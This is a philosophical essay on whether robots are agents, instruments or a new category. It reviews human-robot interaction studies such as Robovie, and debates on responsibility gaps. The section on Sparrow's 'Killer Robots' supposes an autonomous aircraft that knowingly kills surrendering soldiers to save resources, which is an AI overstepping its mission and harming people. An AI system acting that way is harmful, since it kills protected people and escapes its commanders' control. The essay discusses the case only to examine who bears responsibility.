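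Arnold and Scheutz focus on how people should design such robots and deliberately leave open what a robot is. But their examples raise the question of how many agents there are when a company runs one model in a thousand humanoids. If each robot has its own copy of the model, its own camera images and its own task, there seem to be a thousand separate systems. If a central computer receives all the images and assigns every movement, it seems better to speak of one system with a thousand bodies. Arnold and Scheutz similarly describe Amazon's warehouse robots, which share information and coordinate their movements, as one system with many parts.

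Counting bodies cannot distinguish a single system controlling a thousand robots from a thousand separate robots, because both have a thousand bodies. An experimenter would have to intervene, for example by blocking one robot's path. If the others change their plans to compensate, that is evidence of a single system with a shared goal. If they carry on as before, they are more likely to be separate. The same test works for a thousand copies of a program on a server, so a system doesn't need its own body to be one agent among many.

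Exposure to damage also matters differently when a model can have many bodies. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a road-repair robot that could save a child by putting itself in the way of traffic. The sacrifice makes sense if another robot can easily take over its work. An irreplaceable rescue robot may have a reason to hold back, but only because it could no longer rescue others. Arnold and Scheutz do not think it has interests of its own. The damage harms the robot's owners and the people who need it, as the loss of an ambulance would. A guide dog killed by a car is itself harmed, even if the charity can quickly supply another dog.

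### Agents without bodies

Software agents can do long jobs, such as repairing a large program, without a body, and they can meet Butlin's standard. The humanoid that fetched the medicine got much of its ability to plan from a model that can also do such jobs.

A software agent runs on a server, which is a material object that somebody could smash. But if the server is a body in the relevant sense, every running program has one, and premise 4 no longer explains what is special about robots. It is more natural to say with Miller that an agent can have a limited world, such as a game, and a limited degree of agency within it. A software agent's world, which includes files, messages and other programs, is not obviously smaller than a robot vacuum's world of a few rooms.

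Enactive theorists reject software agents for reasons other than their lack of arms. *Transforming Agency* (2024) finds that large language models fail all three conditions. ChatGPT does not have to sustain itself, its goals come from outside, and it mostly reacts to what people type. The paper also takes ChatGPT's repetitive answers as a sign that it cannot recognize failure by itself. This fits a chatbot of 2024 better than a software agent that tests its own repairs and tries something else when a test fails. The paper allows that such extensions make a model more of a source of its interactions. But neither a software agent that repairs programs nor a humanoid that folds towels has to do that work in order to exist.

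The robot and the program therefore have the same status under both approaches. Neither is an agent by enactive standards, and both may be agents by functional standards. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) cautions that showing some agent-like qualities is still categorically different from having agency. One cannot assume that a robot has agency just because it has a body as well as all the qualities of a software agent.

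### Whether interaction itself could be the mind

Some defenders of embodied cognition would say that all these comparisons put agency in the wrong place. A weak version of their view holds only that a body helps a mind to work, while a strong version holds that the interaction between body and world *constitutes* cognition, so that opening the drawer is part of the robot's thinking and not just a result of it. If the strong version is right, a robot in a real kitchen would have a mental life that the same controller could not have on its own.

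The philosopher Riccardo Manzotti objects that "constitutes" is a problematic notion with no obvious empirical or technical advantage. No experiment seems able to show that the drawer's movement is part of a robot's cognition rather than a cause of changes in the robot, and an engineer would build the robot the same way under either description. Manzotti also accuses such theories of circularity. The granite outcrop illustrates the danger, because it interacts with the wind all day. If only some interactions are cognitive, a theory needs a way to pick them out, and defining them as "those of a mind" explains nothing.

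Enactive theorists can answer Manzotti's criticism because they identify the relevant interactions by how they help maintain the system. The criticism is therefore more damaging to theories that rely on interaction alone. But those theories would have supported the case for ordinary robots, which interact with kitchens without maintaining themselves.

### What a body changes

A robot's body matters to the people nearby, even if it does not make the robot an agent. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, argues that the ethics of robots should not be treated as the ethics of AI with a body added. Software can treat people unfairly, invade their privacy or deny them opportunities. A robot can do all of this and can also hit someone, block a doorway or touch a person who doesn't want to be touched. It could pass every test for bias and still be unacceptable because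 it cannot stop safely. Its physical presence also affects how people respond to it, whether or not it is an agent.

These differences are important, but they do not separate instruments from agents. Küçükuncular points out that some of them arise however simple the robot's software is. A remotely operated digger can crush a foot, and people can fence it off without deciding whether it is an agent. Küçükuncular also accepts that if being a moral patient depends on conscious experience, it does not in principle depend on having a body, so a conscious program would be a moral patient just as a conscious robot would.

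Of the six senses of embodiment Ziemke lists, only the living one has a good claim to change what kind of thing a system is, and that is because a living body's processes sustain one another, whatever the body is made of. No robot among the test cases has such a body, so Premise 4 is false of them. Their bodies do increase what they can bring about, but that is a difference of degree. On the enactive view, a future robot that had to keep rebuilding itself would be an agent like the guide dog, even though people had made it, and not something halfway between the dog and the vacuum.

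## How people classify robots

A robot's body may also affect what people take the robot to be. In *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011), Peter Kahn and colleagues proposed that "personified" robots and similar embodied computer systems may represent a new ontological category. They used "ontology" to cover both the basic categories of being and the ways of distinguishing them. Experiments on people can directly test only how people distinguish the categories.

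*Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022) describes a hypothesis under which today's adults may keep treating robots as exceptions to the division between animate beings and inanimate objects, but children who grow up among advanced social robots will have a third category alongside "animal" and "artefact".

### Children who watched a robot go into a closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. For about 15 minutes, Robovie chatted with each child, explained some coral in an aquarium, asked for help with a ball that was in its way and played I Spy. It also asked for a hug, and 94% gave it one. Then an experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie said that this was unfair, that the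 experimenter had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter led it into the closet by the arm anyway.

In interviews lasting about 50 minutes, 79% of the children said that Robovie was intelligent, 60% that it had feelings and 77% that it could be their friend. Just over half (54%) thought it was wrong to have put Robovie in the closet, while 98% thought it would be wrong to do this to a person and none objected to doing it to a broom. Yet only 14% said that a person could not own Robovie, and 11% that a person could not sell it.

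The children also disagreed about whether Robovie was a living being. While 14% said yes and 48% said no, the other 38% would not choose. One child called it "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues compare this to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. Orange is a mixture of the two but also a colour of its own, and they speculate that robots may turn out to be a category of their own in the same way.

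The 38% included children who put Robovie between living and not living and others who thought it was neither. Kahn and colleagues counted these answers together, but only the first places robots on a scale from not living to living, as lukewarm water falls between cold and hot. The second puts them in a separate category, as fungi are neither plants nor animals. Being alive is also a poor guide to whether something acts. A carrot is alive, but hardly anybody thinks it acts, and a child could be certain that Robovie was not alive and still regard it as an agent.

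These answers are also very weak evidence of what Robovie was, because hidden experimenters controlled the robot throughout and the children were really responding to a person's behaviour. Near the end, the interviewer mentioned another child who suspected that somebody at a computer was in control, and 81% of the children said that this child was wrong. Kahn and colleagues used hidden operators so that Robovie could do things that it could not do by itself but that future robots might. That is a sensible way to study how people will respond to such robots.

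The 15-year-olds were more sceptical than the younger children. 43% of them thought Robovie had feelings, compared with about two thirds of the 9- and 12-year-olds. Kahn and colleagues did not test adults, so they could not tell whether scepticism would keep growing with age. Weisman's review suggests that it does, at least about whether robots are alive. In most studies, only very young children are confused about this, and older children and adults agree that robots are machines. But people of all ages readily treat robots as having goals and memories.

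### Students who lost $20 to a robot

*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports a companion experiment on whether people would blame a robot that had treated them badly. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, which was again under remote control. According to Ackerman's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, Robovie made small talk and then offered the student $20 for finding at least seven items in two minutes. The researchers had made the task so easy that everybody succeeded, but Robovie always insisted that the student had found only five. Some students accused the robot of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

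In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some extent. On average, they held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine. Ackerman adds that they split evenly between calling Robovie just technology and placing it between technology and a human. Half thought it was conscious, but only about 30% thought it had emotions.

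About half of the students chose an intermediate description of what Robovie was. This is better evidence that individual students placed the robot between a person and a vending machine than an average blame rating halfway between the two would be. The average would also fall in the middle if 20 students had blamed Robovie as much as a person and 20 had not blamed it at all.

The vending machine is also a weak comparison for testing whether robots are special. Robovie chatted with the students about bonsai trees before telling them they had miscounted, while a vending machine that keeps someone's money doesn't talk to them. A chatbot that behaved as Robovie did might get just as much blame, and then the students' category would be things that talk rather than robots.

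### Plants, germs and spirits

Other researchers have looked for a third category and not found one. Gaudiello et al. studied teenagers in *The ontological and functional status of robots* (2015), and their result fits the scepticism of Kahn's oldest group. Fortunati et al. (2021) showed 62 students four real robots, and the students rated all four low on mental functions and even lower on the ability to feel emotions.

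Mays, Lei and Katz (2020), in *Living with Robots*, analysed 591 survey comments about robots. The most common theme, in 32.5% of the comments, was that a robot is a tool or machine. Relationships between humans and robots came next, at 26.9%, and only 10.0% were about whether robots are alive or how they look. People chose what to write about, so those who wrote the other two thirds of the comments didn't necessarily reject the word "tool". Someone who wrote about falling in love with a robot may also have thought of it as a machine. Mays and colleagues suggest that people may intend to treat robots as mere tools and still respond to them socially by reflex.

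Weisman accepts that people find robots hard to classify but denies that this kind of difficulty is new. Young children struggle to decide whether plants are alive, even though plants have always been part of human life. Viruses reproduce and evolve but are inert on their own. A ghost is an agent that is by definition no longer alive. People have lived with these cases without a sharp division between animate and inanimate, so the difficulty of classifying robots does not show that a new category is emerging.

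Robots may still be hard to classify for a new reason. Weisman suggests that people consider them animate in some senses and inanimate in others, whereas plants, germs and spirits may seem to be neither. Weisman describes the difference by separating what kind of thing something is from what causes affect it. Gravity, illness, goals and relationships all affect human beings. Adults see robots as subject to physical causes and to psychological ones such as goals and memory, but not to biological ones. Many people think of spirits as having goals and relationships but not as subject to illness or gravity.

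This seems to describe the ordinary attitude to robots better than "half living" does. Someone can say that the humanoid is looking for the medicine, and that it will never catch a cold, without being confused or needing a third category. Weisman points out that a child who learns how cells use food may notice how much plants and animals have in common and form the wider category of living things. People could similarly widen the category of agents to include robots along with dogs and companies, instead of adding a third category.

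### Robots compared with chatbots and game players

If a new category depends on having a body, people should rate robots differently from AI systems without one. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the United States to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, a hard drive, an ant, a corporation and a toddler. Each person saw 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. Each rating was based on two questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 100.

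| Rating | What the questions asked | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Can it make plans, work towards goals and control itself? | Jennie, a robot puppy: 22 | Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy: 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Can it feel pain and pleasure? | Roomba, a robot vacuum: 5 | Jennie: 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Is it wrong for it to harm someone, and is it responsible for bad outcomes? | Roomba: 23 | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car: 55 | 94 |
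| Moral patiency | Is it wrong to harm it, and does it deserve moral concern? | Roomba: 18 | Jennie: 36 | 95 |

The robots did not score higher on agency than the other systems. Cicero and AlphaZero, which play games and have no bodies, scored highest. The humanoid Sophia and the Tesla were close behind, but the Roomba was in the lowest group with Siri and Alexa, and Jennie came last. The chatbots were near the middle. On this evidence, people credit a system with agency based on what they think it can do, such as the planning needed to play Diplomacy.

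The ratings for moral agency were also mixed. People rated the Tesla about as highly as a chimpanzee, but Sophia and two chatbots, Wysa and Replika, were just behind the Tesla. Ladak and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how much harm each system could do, since a car can kill someone and a mental health chatbot can do serious psychological damage. That would also explain why Cicero scored so low for moral agency although it scored highest for agency.

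A body seems to matter most for moral patiency. The four AI systems with the highest scores (Jennie, Sophia, the robot dog Spot and the Tesla) all have bodies. But the Roomba also has a body and scored lowest of the 14 systems, all of which scored well below an ant.

As a group, the AI systems had low to moderate agency and little experience, a profile unlike that of the objects, animals or humans. Ladak and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory of a new ontological category. But such a category would include Cicero and ChatGPT, so it would not be specific to robots. The profile also resembles a weaker version of the corporation's, with more agency than experience, and people fit corporations into their view of the world long before robots existed.

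These scores are no better at measuring where something stands between instruments and agents. Cicero scored clearly below the ant but not significantly below the toddler, which implies that people gave ants more agency than toddlers. They may have been thinking about toddlers' self-control. Many participants did not know the systems, so the descriptions probably influenced the results too. The description of Cicero mentioned negotiation and deception, while Jennie's mentioned realistic responses to touch.

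### A robot in the room and a robot on a screen

*Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) describes an experiment by Logan and colleagues (2019) in which children aged 3 to 10 in a hospital chatted, sang and played games with Huggable, a robot bear controlled by a member of staff. Some children met the moving robot in person, some saw it on video, and others had the robot in front of them but motionless. The children's language expressed more joy and less sadness with the moving bear, both in person and on video, than with the motionless one.

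The motionless bear had the same body and was in the same hospital, so physical presence alone did not produce the response. But the experiment measured the children's feelings, and the children might have classified the bear the same way in all three groups.

### Robots as depictions of agents

Clark and Fischer use results like these to argue that people need no new category for social robots, because they can already classify them as depictions. Someone who looks at Michelangelo's *David* can think about the block of marble, the carved figure or the biblical David it portrays. Similarly, someone who meets the humanoid Asimo can think about its machinery, its human-like form or the character it portrays. People interact with the character as they would with a hand puppet, and they know all along that there is a machine in front of them.

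In one of Clark and Fischer's examples, a robot called Smooth brings water to three Danish adults and says "Cheers!" in English. A woman lifts her glass and says "Cheers" back, although Smooth has no arms and could not drink with her. A moment later, she talks to her friends in Danish in front of it, which would be rude if Smooth were a person. Clark and Fischer's explanation is that she answers the character and then turns away from the machine, without changing her mind about what Smooth is.

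Clark had made a similar argument in 2008, and Kahn and colleagues replied to it in the closet study. They pointed out that the children kept to their views for over an hour, even when interviewers challenged them. They also cited an experiment by Rachel Severson, who asked 7- and 10-year-olds whether they had to pretend that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel their touch. The children's answers showed that they were pretending about a stuffed dog, but those who credited Pleo with such qualities said they were not pretending about it. This is good evidence against deliberate make-believe. It is less effective against Clark and Fischer, who compare talking to a robot with being absorbed in a film, which doesn't require a decision to pretend.

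Several commentators objected that people treat robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer (2023) reply in *On depicting social agents* that if people see a robot "as" a real agent, this implies that it is not one. That does not hold in general, since patients can see a young doctor as a real doctor and be correct. Clark and Fischer also define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with humans, which excludes every robot, whatever it can do.

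Tom Ziemke and Sam Thellman describe a pedestrian who wonders whether a driverless car has seen them. They think it more natural to say the pedestrian is interacting with the car than with an imaginary character. Clark and Fischer reply that this is not a social interaction, because the car and the pedestrian only predict each other's movements and do not communicate. Even if that is true, their theory seems to leave out driverless cars, along with thermostats and most robot vacuums, which do not portray anybody.

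Clark and Fischer's warning about metaphor is more convincing. In one survey, people rated how much "free will" a programmable hugging pillow had. Clark and Fischer think the same people would have said no if asked whether it *literally* had any. Some of the agency people attributed to Cicero may likewise have been figurative.

Ori Friedman and Arber Tasimi proposed that people may see robots as genuine agents with limited minds and limited moral worth. Robots would then be much like simple animals, and people would not need a new category or a theory of puppets to make sense of them.

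Even if people treat robots as depictions, robots could still be agents. An actor who plays a waiter depicts an agent and is also one, and if the actor brings real soup to the table, he has really served it. Clark and Fischer distinguish depictions by actors from depictions by props, whose characters depend on someone outside the scene, and they classify robots as props. But whether a humanoid that finds a person's medicine is more like an actor or a puppet depends on whether it is an agent, and the audience's attitude can't settle that.

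### From how people sort robots to what robots are

Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, point out that Clark and Fischer sometimes make a philosophical claim about what robots are and sometimes a psychological claim about how people think of them. The same two claims are easy to confuse in Kahn's hypothesis. To get from the way people respond to robots to the conclusion that robots are a class apart, one has to establish all of the following:

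1. People describe robots as having a mix of properties that neither objects nor persons have.
2. They mean it literally.
3. They are right that robots have this mix.
4. The mix makes robots a kind of their own.

The experiments mostly support the claim about how people describe robots, but they are less clear about whether people mean what they say. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, discusses the view that people predict a robot's behaviour in the same way whether or not they mean it. Two people could both expect Robovie to protest because it "wants" to finish the game, even if only one of them thinks it really wants anything. Their behaviour towards the robot would then not reveal which of them believed it had wants.

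Sincere beliefs can also be wrong, and most of the children were wrong about who was controlling Robovie. Even a correct description of an unusual mix of features does not establish a new kind. A bat is a mammal, though somebody might reasonably place it between birds and mice because it has wings and fur.

We can infer that robots are a separate category from the fact that people classify them separately, if the category depends on how people treat its members. A banknote, for example, is money because people accept it as money. Being a member of the family may also depend partly on how people treat the member, so owners who counted their AIBO robot dogs as family may have made them family in that sense. Relational theories extend the idea to moral status. The inference is much less plausible for agency, because the guide dog goes after the bread in the garden whether or not anybody regards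 it as an agent, and a puppet would not start to act if the whole audience believed it could.

People's classifications can also be good evidence of facts that don't depend on what people think, provided that they respond to the right features. An experienced birdwatcher's opinion that a bird is a hawk is evidence that it is one, because the birdwatcher would have said something different about a pigeon. For robots, the question is whether people change their answer when they learn who is in control. An earlier survey that Ladak and colleagues describe weakly suggests that they might. Among eight real AI systems, participants attributed the least agency to Beam, a robot that lets someone appear by video in another place. Beam has a body and moves around a room, but participants apparently did not credit it with its user's actions.

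## Responsibility when a robot does harm

The students who lost $20 to Robovie blamed it more than they would a vending machine and less than they would a person. Some philosophers think robots really do fall between instruments and agents, whatever impression they make on people. A robot that learns may act too independently for its makers and users to control, yet it seems pointless to blame the robot. It would then have too much agency to be an ordinary instrument and too little to be a moral agent, and it could injure someone without anyone being responsible.

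### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The full argument also depends on premises 3 and 4 below, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow defended in 2007.

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Learning machines do some harm that nobody who made or used them could control or foresee.
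3. The machines cannot be responsible for it either.
4. Somebody ought to be responsible for it.
5. Therefore, there is harm for which somebody ought to be responsible and nobody is.

Matthias illustrates the first premise with a candle. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no buyer could have foreseen that. Similarly, when a manufacturer explains in an operating manual how a machine will behave, it gives the buyer control of the machine and therefore responsibility for it.

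Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias imagines an improved version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that tries out different ways of walking and discovers that galloping saves battery power. While galloping through the flat, it injures a small child. No programmer wrote the gallop, and the parents may have had no reason to expect it. Somebody could find the faulty line in a traditional program, but nobody can predict a neural network's behaviour by reading the numbers inside it. If a robot learns by trial and error in people's homes, some of its mistakes will happen around the people who live there.

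Nobody in the example controlled the gallop, but the manufacturer could have reduced the risk by limiting the robot's speed or stopping it from experimenting near children. Matthias discusses a similar case, in which a learning lift strands an executive on the 34th floor. He grants in a note that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". It seems to be the main point, since people are often responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible for the risk without knowing whom the car will hit. Many of today's robots also leave the factory with a network that no longer changes, so their makers can at least test the version they sell.

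### Sparrow's robot war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows that they want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if somebody can answer for each death in it, because killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them like vermin.

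The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. And the more the aircraft learns from experience, the less its choices reflect what the programmers did. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer is a better candidate for blame, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and if the aircraft really selects its own targets, Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair at some point to blame the officer for its choices.

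The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow holds that someone can be responsible only if others could punish them, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or scrap it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to pity. A robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so the army would lose its reason for sending robots.

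Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He describes a "conceptual space" between things too simple to affect anybody else's responsibility and agents who are fully responsible. This is the clearest argument for a middle position, but Sparrow's own example of something already in that space is a child soldier. Such children do not understand the moral weight of their choices, but their commanders do not fully control those choices. So even if Sparrow is right, robots would only be minimal agents, as children already are.

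His argument about the officer also relies on two senses of "autonomous". Sparrow says that an autonomous agent acts for ends of its own, and that nobody else is responsible for what it does. That describes personal autonomy, whereas an aircraft that picks targets for an army may have only operational autonomy. Even personal autonomy doesn't clear everyone else of responsibility. A contract killer is an adult who could refuse the job, but the killer and the client are both responsible for the murder. Sparrow could reply that the client wants the victim dead, while the officer never wanted a massacre. That difference is real, but it makes the officer's responsibility depend on whether sending the aircraft out was reckless.

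### Different things people want from responsibility

The dispute has lasted partly because people want several things when they ask who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain to the victims what happened, no official who answers to the public, or nobody whose job it was to prevent the harm.

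A remedy for one responsibility gap may not work for another. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check" by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. Grieving relatives would then know whom to confront, and that person would have a strong reason to be careful. But accepting responsibility in advance cannot make that person guilty of an attack they could neither foresee nor prevent.

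The political theorist Elke Schwarz still considered the gap open in September 2026. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in *Ethics & International Affairs*, she complains that the debate over military AI has become one about legal compliance. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and argues that responsibility is a relation between people, in which those who use force have to answer to those it affects.

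### Nyholm on supervised agency

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that unpredictability alone cannot create a responsibility gap. If you switch on a dangerous machine knowing that it behaves at random, you are responsible for what it does. A gap would require the machine to be an agent acting independently of people. Nyholm accepts that driverless cars and military robots are agents, but denies that they act independently.

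He distinguishes several levels of agency. An agent with *basic agency* pursues goals using representations of its surroundings. An agent with *principled agency* also follows rules about how to pursue them. *Supervised agency* adds an authority that can stop the agent or take over. *Responsible agency* requires an agent to understand criticism of what it does, and to defend or change its conduct in response.

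A driverless car has supervised agency because it heads for a destination and obeys traffic rules, and people can stop it or rewrite its software. But it cannot argue about whether it should have overtaken a cyclist. A small child is in much the same position, though in many more areas of life.

Nyholm then asks whose idea the activity was. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. But if the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks that the raking goes as the parent wants, the two are gardening together, even if the child does most of the work. The car resembles the child with the rake, because other people chose its destination and its rules.

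To show what this means for responsibility, Nyholm describes an adult and a child robbing a bank. The adult started the robbery and supervises it, ready to give orders, while the child holds the gun and does most of the work. Nyholm argues that just as the adult is responsible for the robbery, the people who start, supervise and manage a robot's actions are responsible for those actions. The difficult question is which of these people bears the most responsibility.

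Google and Tesla assigned responsibility differently after two crashes in 2016. In February, one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California. Nobody was hurt, and Google admitted "some responsibility" and promised to make its cars better at predicting what buses do. In May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the car died. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks the person in the car is responsible if they supervise the driving, but the engineers are responsible if they monitor the cars and keep adjusting them.

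But naming somebody as the supervisor doesn't give them control. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whom Nyholm discusses, argue that crashes will be so rare that nobody could reasonably be expected to stay alert enough to step in. If they are right, Tesla's answer would often blame a person for failing at something people can't do. Nyholm's questions are more useful than job titles. He asks, among other things, who can stop the car, who is best placed to watch it, and whose preferences its driving style follows. He leaves open how to divide responsibility between a passenger who chooses the destination and a company that decides how the car gets there. He also accepts that a robot nobody could control might create a real gap in responsibility.

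### Köhler on using agents as instruments

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that these machines have supervised agency but denies that they act together with their supervisors. Two strangers who happen to be walking side by side are not taking a walk together. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, Anna and Ben intend to walk together only if three conditions are met.

1. Anna intends that they take the walk, and so does Ben.
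2. Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
3. Both of them know all this, and know that the other knows it.

A passenger and the car taking them home need not meet even the first condition. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if it intends anything, intends to reach an address. Neither has to intend that *they* drive home. Nyholm might say that he means joint action under a chain of command, but Köhler replies that the best-developed version of Bratman's theory for such cases keeps the first condition. Other theories are even less favourable to Nyholm. Margaret Gilbert bases joint action on commitments that only moral agents could make, and Searle bases it on a biological capacity.

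A humanoid that helps somebody make a bed comes closer to acting jointly. It has to fit its movements to the other person's, and it might represent the made bed as something they will achieve together. Köhler allows that machines could meet Bratman's conditions, but thinks that few will need to. Responsibility may not depend on whether the machine acts jointly, since the adult in the bank robbery seems responsible for using the child whether or not the child shared the plan.

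Köhler therefore looks at minimal agents that people have long used as instruments, such as police dogs. Anyone who trains and sells police dogs must train them well enough for the job, make sure that a handler can control them and warn buyers about the risks. The handler must not set a dog on bystanders, or use it where the danger to them is too great. Whoever breaks these rules is responsible if the dog bites the wrong person. Köhler thinks similar rules apply to the makers and users of robots, and that theirs should be stricter because they have more control.

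On this view, the dog's agency does not affect how much risk its handler may take. If a dog and a machine that works partly at random each have a 5% chance of injuring a bystander, using either one needs the same justification.

Köhler also answers the worry about foresight. If nobody has any idea what an armed robot will do, sending it into battle is reckless, and whoever sends it is responsible for the result. More often, the makers have tested a robot and found it reliable but cannot rule out a rare failure. If the risk was small and everybody took proper care, Köhler regards the harm as an accident for which nobody is, or ought to be, responsible, so premise 4 is false in such cases.

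Danaher has described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for what a robot did but can find no suitable target. The wish to punish is understandable, but it doesn't show that anybody deserves punishment.

If Köhler is right, a machine can act independently and still be somebody's instrument, so we don't have to place it between instruments and agents. The middle position seemed necessary because the argument for it excluded that possibility. A police dog, like a guide dog, is both an agent and an instrument, and its handler remains responsible.

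### Whether robots are enough like animals

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that people should not model their treatment of robots on animals. They grant that both can be trained and can help or hurt people, but say that only animals suffer. People also build robots from scratch, with full knowledge of their circuits, whereas an animal's owner only trains it. They agree that makers and owners should pay for the damage robots do, but they think this is simply because robots are manufactured products with some unpredictability.

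In *Are robots like animals?* (2019), Danaher replies that people have bred domestic animals for many generations, so these animals are not purely natural either. Detailed knowledge of how something works also doesn't automatically make people responsible for it. Researchers have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without becoming responsible for what it does.

Suffering matters more, because it affects how much control the law can demand from owners. Danaher recalls the neuroscientist José Delgado, who stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. Dog owners could in principle control their dogs this way, but the law doesn't require it, and Danaher suspects the main reason is that it would be cruel. Fitting an off switch to a robot that cannot suffer isn't cruel, so the law can demand more control from the robot's owner. This supports Köhler's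 claim that the rules should be stricter.

In *Toward Abiozoomorphism in Social Robotics?*, Parviainen and Turja (2021) raise a different objection. They oppose calling robots a "companion species", as some researchers do, because a pet has a life of its own and people value that it wants to be with them, whereas a robot stays because it is programmed to. They also worry that people are giving machines the status of actors while still mistreating animals. These are good reasons not to think of a robot dog as a pet, but they don't count against Köhler, who compares the duties of people using dogs and robots, much as one might compare a lorry driver's duties with a rider's.

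Courts already treat liability for dangerous animals differently from liability for ordinary pets. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, explains that the owner of a pet is generally liable only if they knew that this particular animal was dangerous. The owner of a wolf is liable even without such knowledge. The institute suggests that autonomous weapons might be treated like wild animals, and systems with a good safety record like domestic ones.

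This rule would work differently for robots than for dogs, because many robots can run the same software. When a driverless car misjudges a bus, the company learns about every car running that software, whereas an owner whose dog bites a postman learns mainly about that dog. After one crash, the company can no longer say that it had no reason to suspect the rest of the fleet.

### Giving the machine a share

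Floridi and Sanders use permissive criteria for agency, which many machines meet, but they distinguish accountability from responsibility. A machine is accountable for a harm if it is the agent that caused it. To be responsible, it would also need the right sort of intentions, which it may lack. People can respond to an accountable machine by correcting it, disconnecting it from other systems or deleting it, without supposing that it feels guilty.

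An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute discusses Sullins's comparison between a trained service dog and an intelligent machine. Handlers praise a service dog for good work and retrain one that snaps at people, and neither practice requires the dog to understand right and wrong. One advantage of Floridi and Sanders's view is that investigators can identify the machine as the source of a harm without first finding a guilty human. But mechanics also trace a crash to a faulty brake and replace the brake. If accountability leads only to repair or removal, it doesn't reduce the responsibility of the people involved.

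In 2021, Anna Strasser, who defends an intermediate category for some machines, assumed that certain machines could be minimal moral agents without consciousness and asked how they would share responsibility with people. There are two grounds for dividing responsibility among humans. One is ability, including how well each person could predict and influence what happened. The other is an established relationship, such as parent and child or employer and employee. When an adult and a child do something together, both grounds usually give the adult the larger share.

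These two grounds can conflict when a robot is involved. The robot may react faster than the person beside it and predict that person's movements better than the person predicts the robot's. It should then bear more of the responsibility if we judge by ability, but the usual relationship between makers and their products assigns that responsibility to the humans. Strasser suggests that such cases may be a reason to reconsider the established relationships.

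The conflict is real, but it only matters if the robot can bear some responsibility. Greater ability can increase a moral agent's share of responsibility, but it doesn't make something a moral agent. A gifted six-year-old may see further ahead in a chess game than her father does, but he is still the one responsible if the two of them flood the kitchen. It is also hard to say what a robot's share would consist of. If a court gave a robot 40% of the responsibility for an injury, the robot could not pay, make amends or regret what it had done, so in practice that share would fall on nobody, or on the victim.

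Other writers assign responsibility to a larger whole that includes the robot. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* considers agents made up of people and robots. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, argue that a robot can act only in conjunction with the people who deploy and maintain it. That is a good reason to investigate everyone who contributed to a harm. But something can contribute to a harm without being responsible for it, as a bus does when a careless taxi hits it.

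### Whether a reinforcement learner could ever be responsible

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk from 2026, Sripada argues that robots built on reinforcement learning could never become responsible, however much they learn, because somebody has to specify their reward function before learning can start. This function assigns points to outcomes.

In Sripada's example, the reward function favours cheese over grapes. The agent may take a path to the grapes by accident, or because it wrongly believes that the path leads to cheese. But if it knows where the paths lead and makes no mistakes, it can only choose the cheese. It also cannot learn to prefer grapes, because it judges everything it learns by the reward. If the reward function instead favours something bad over something good, the agent cannot knowingly and competently choose the good or learn to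 value it. Sripada concludes that the agent isn't truly responsible for the bad things it does.

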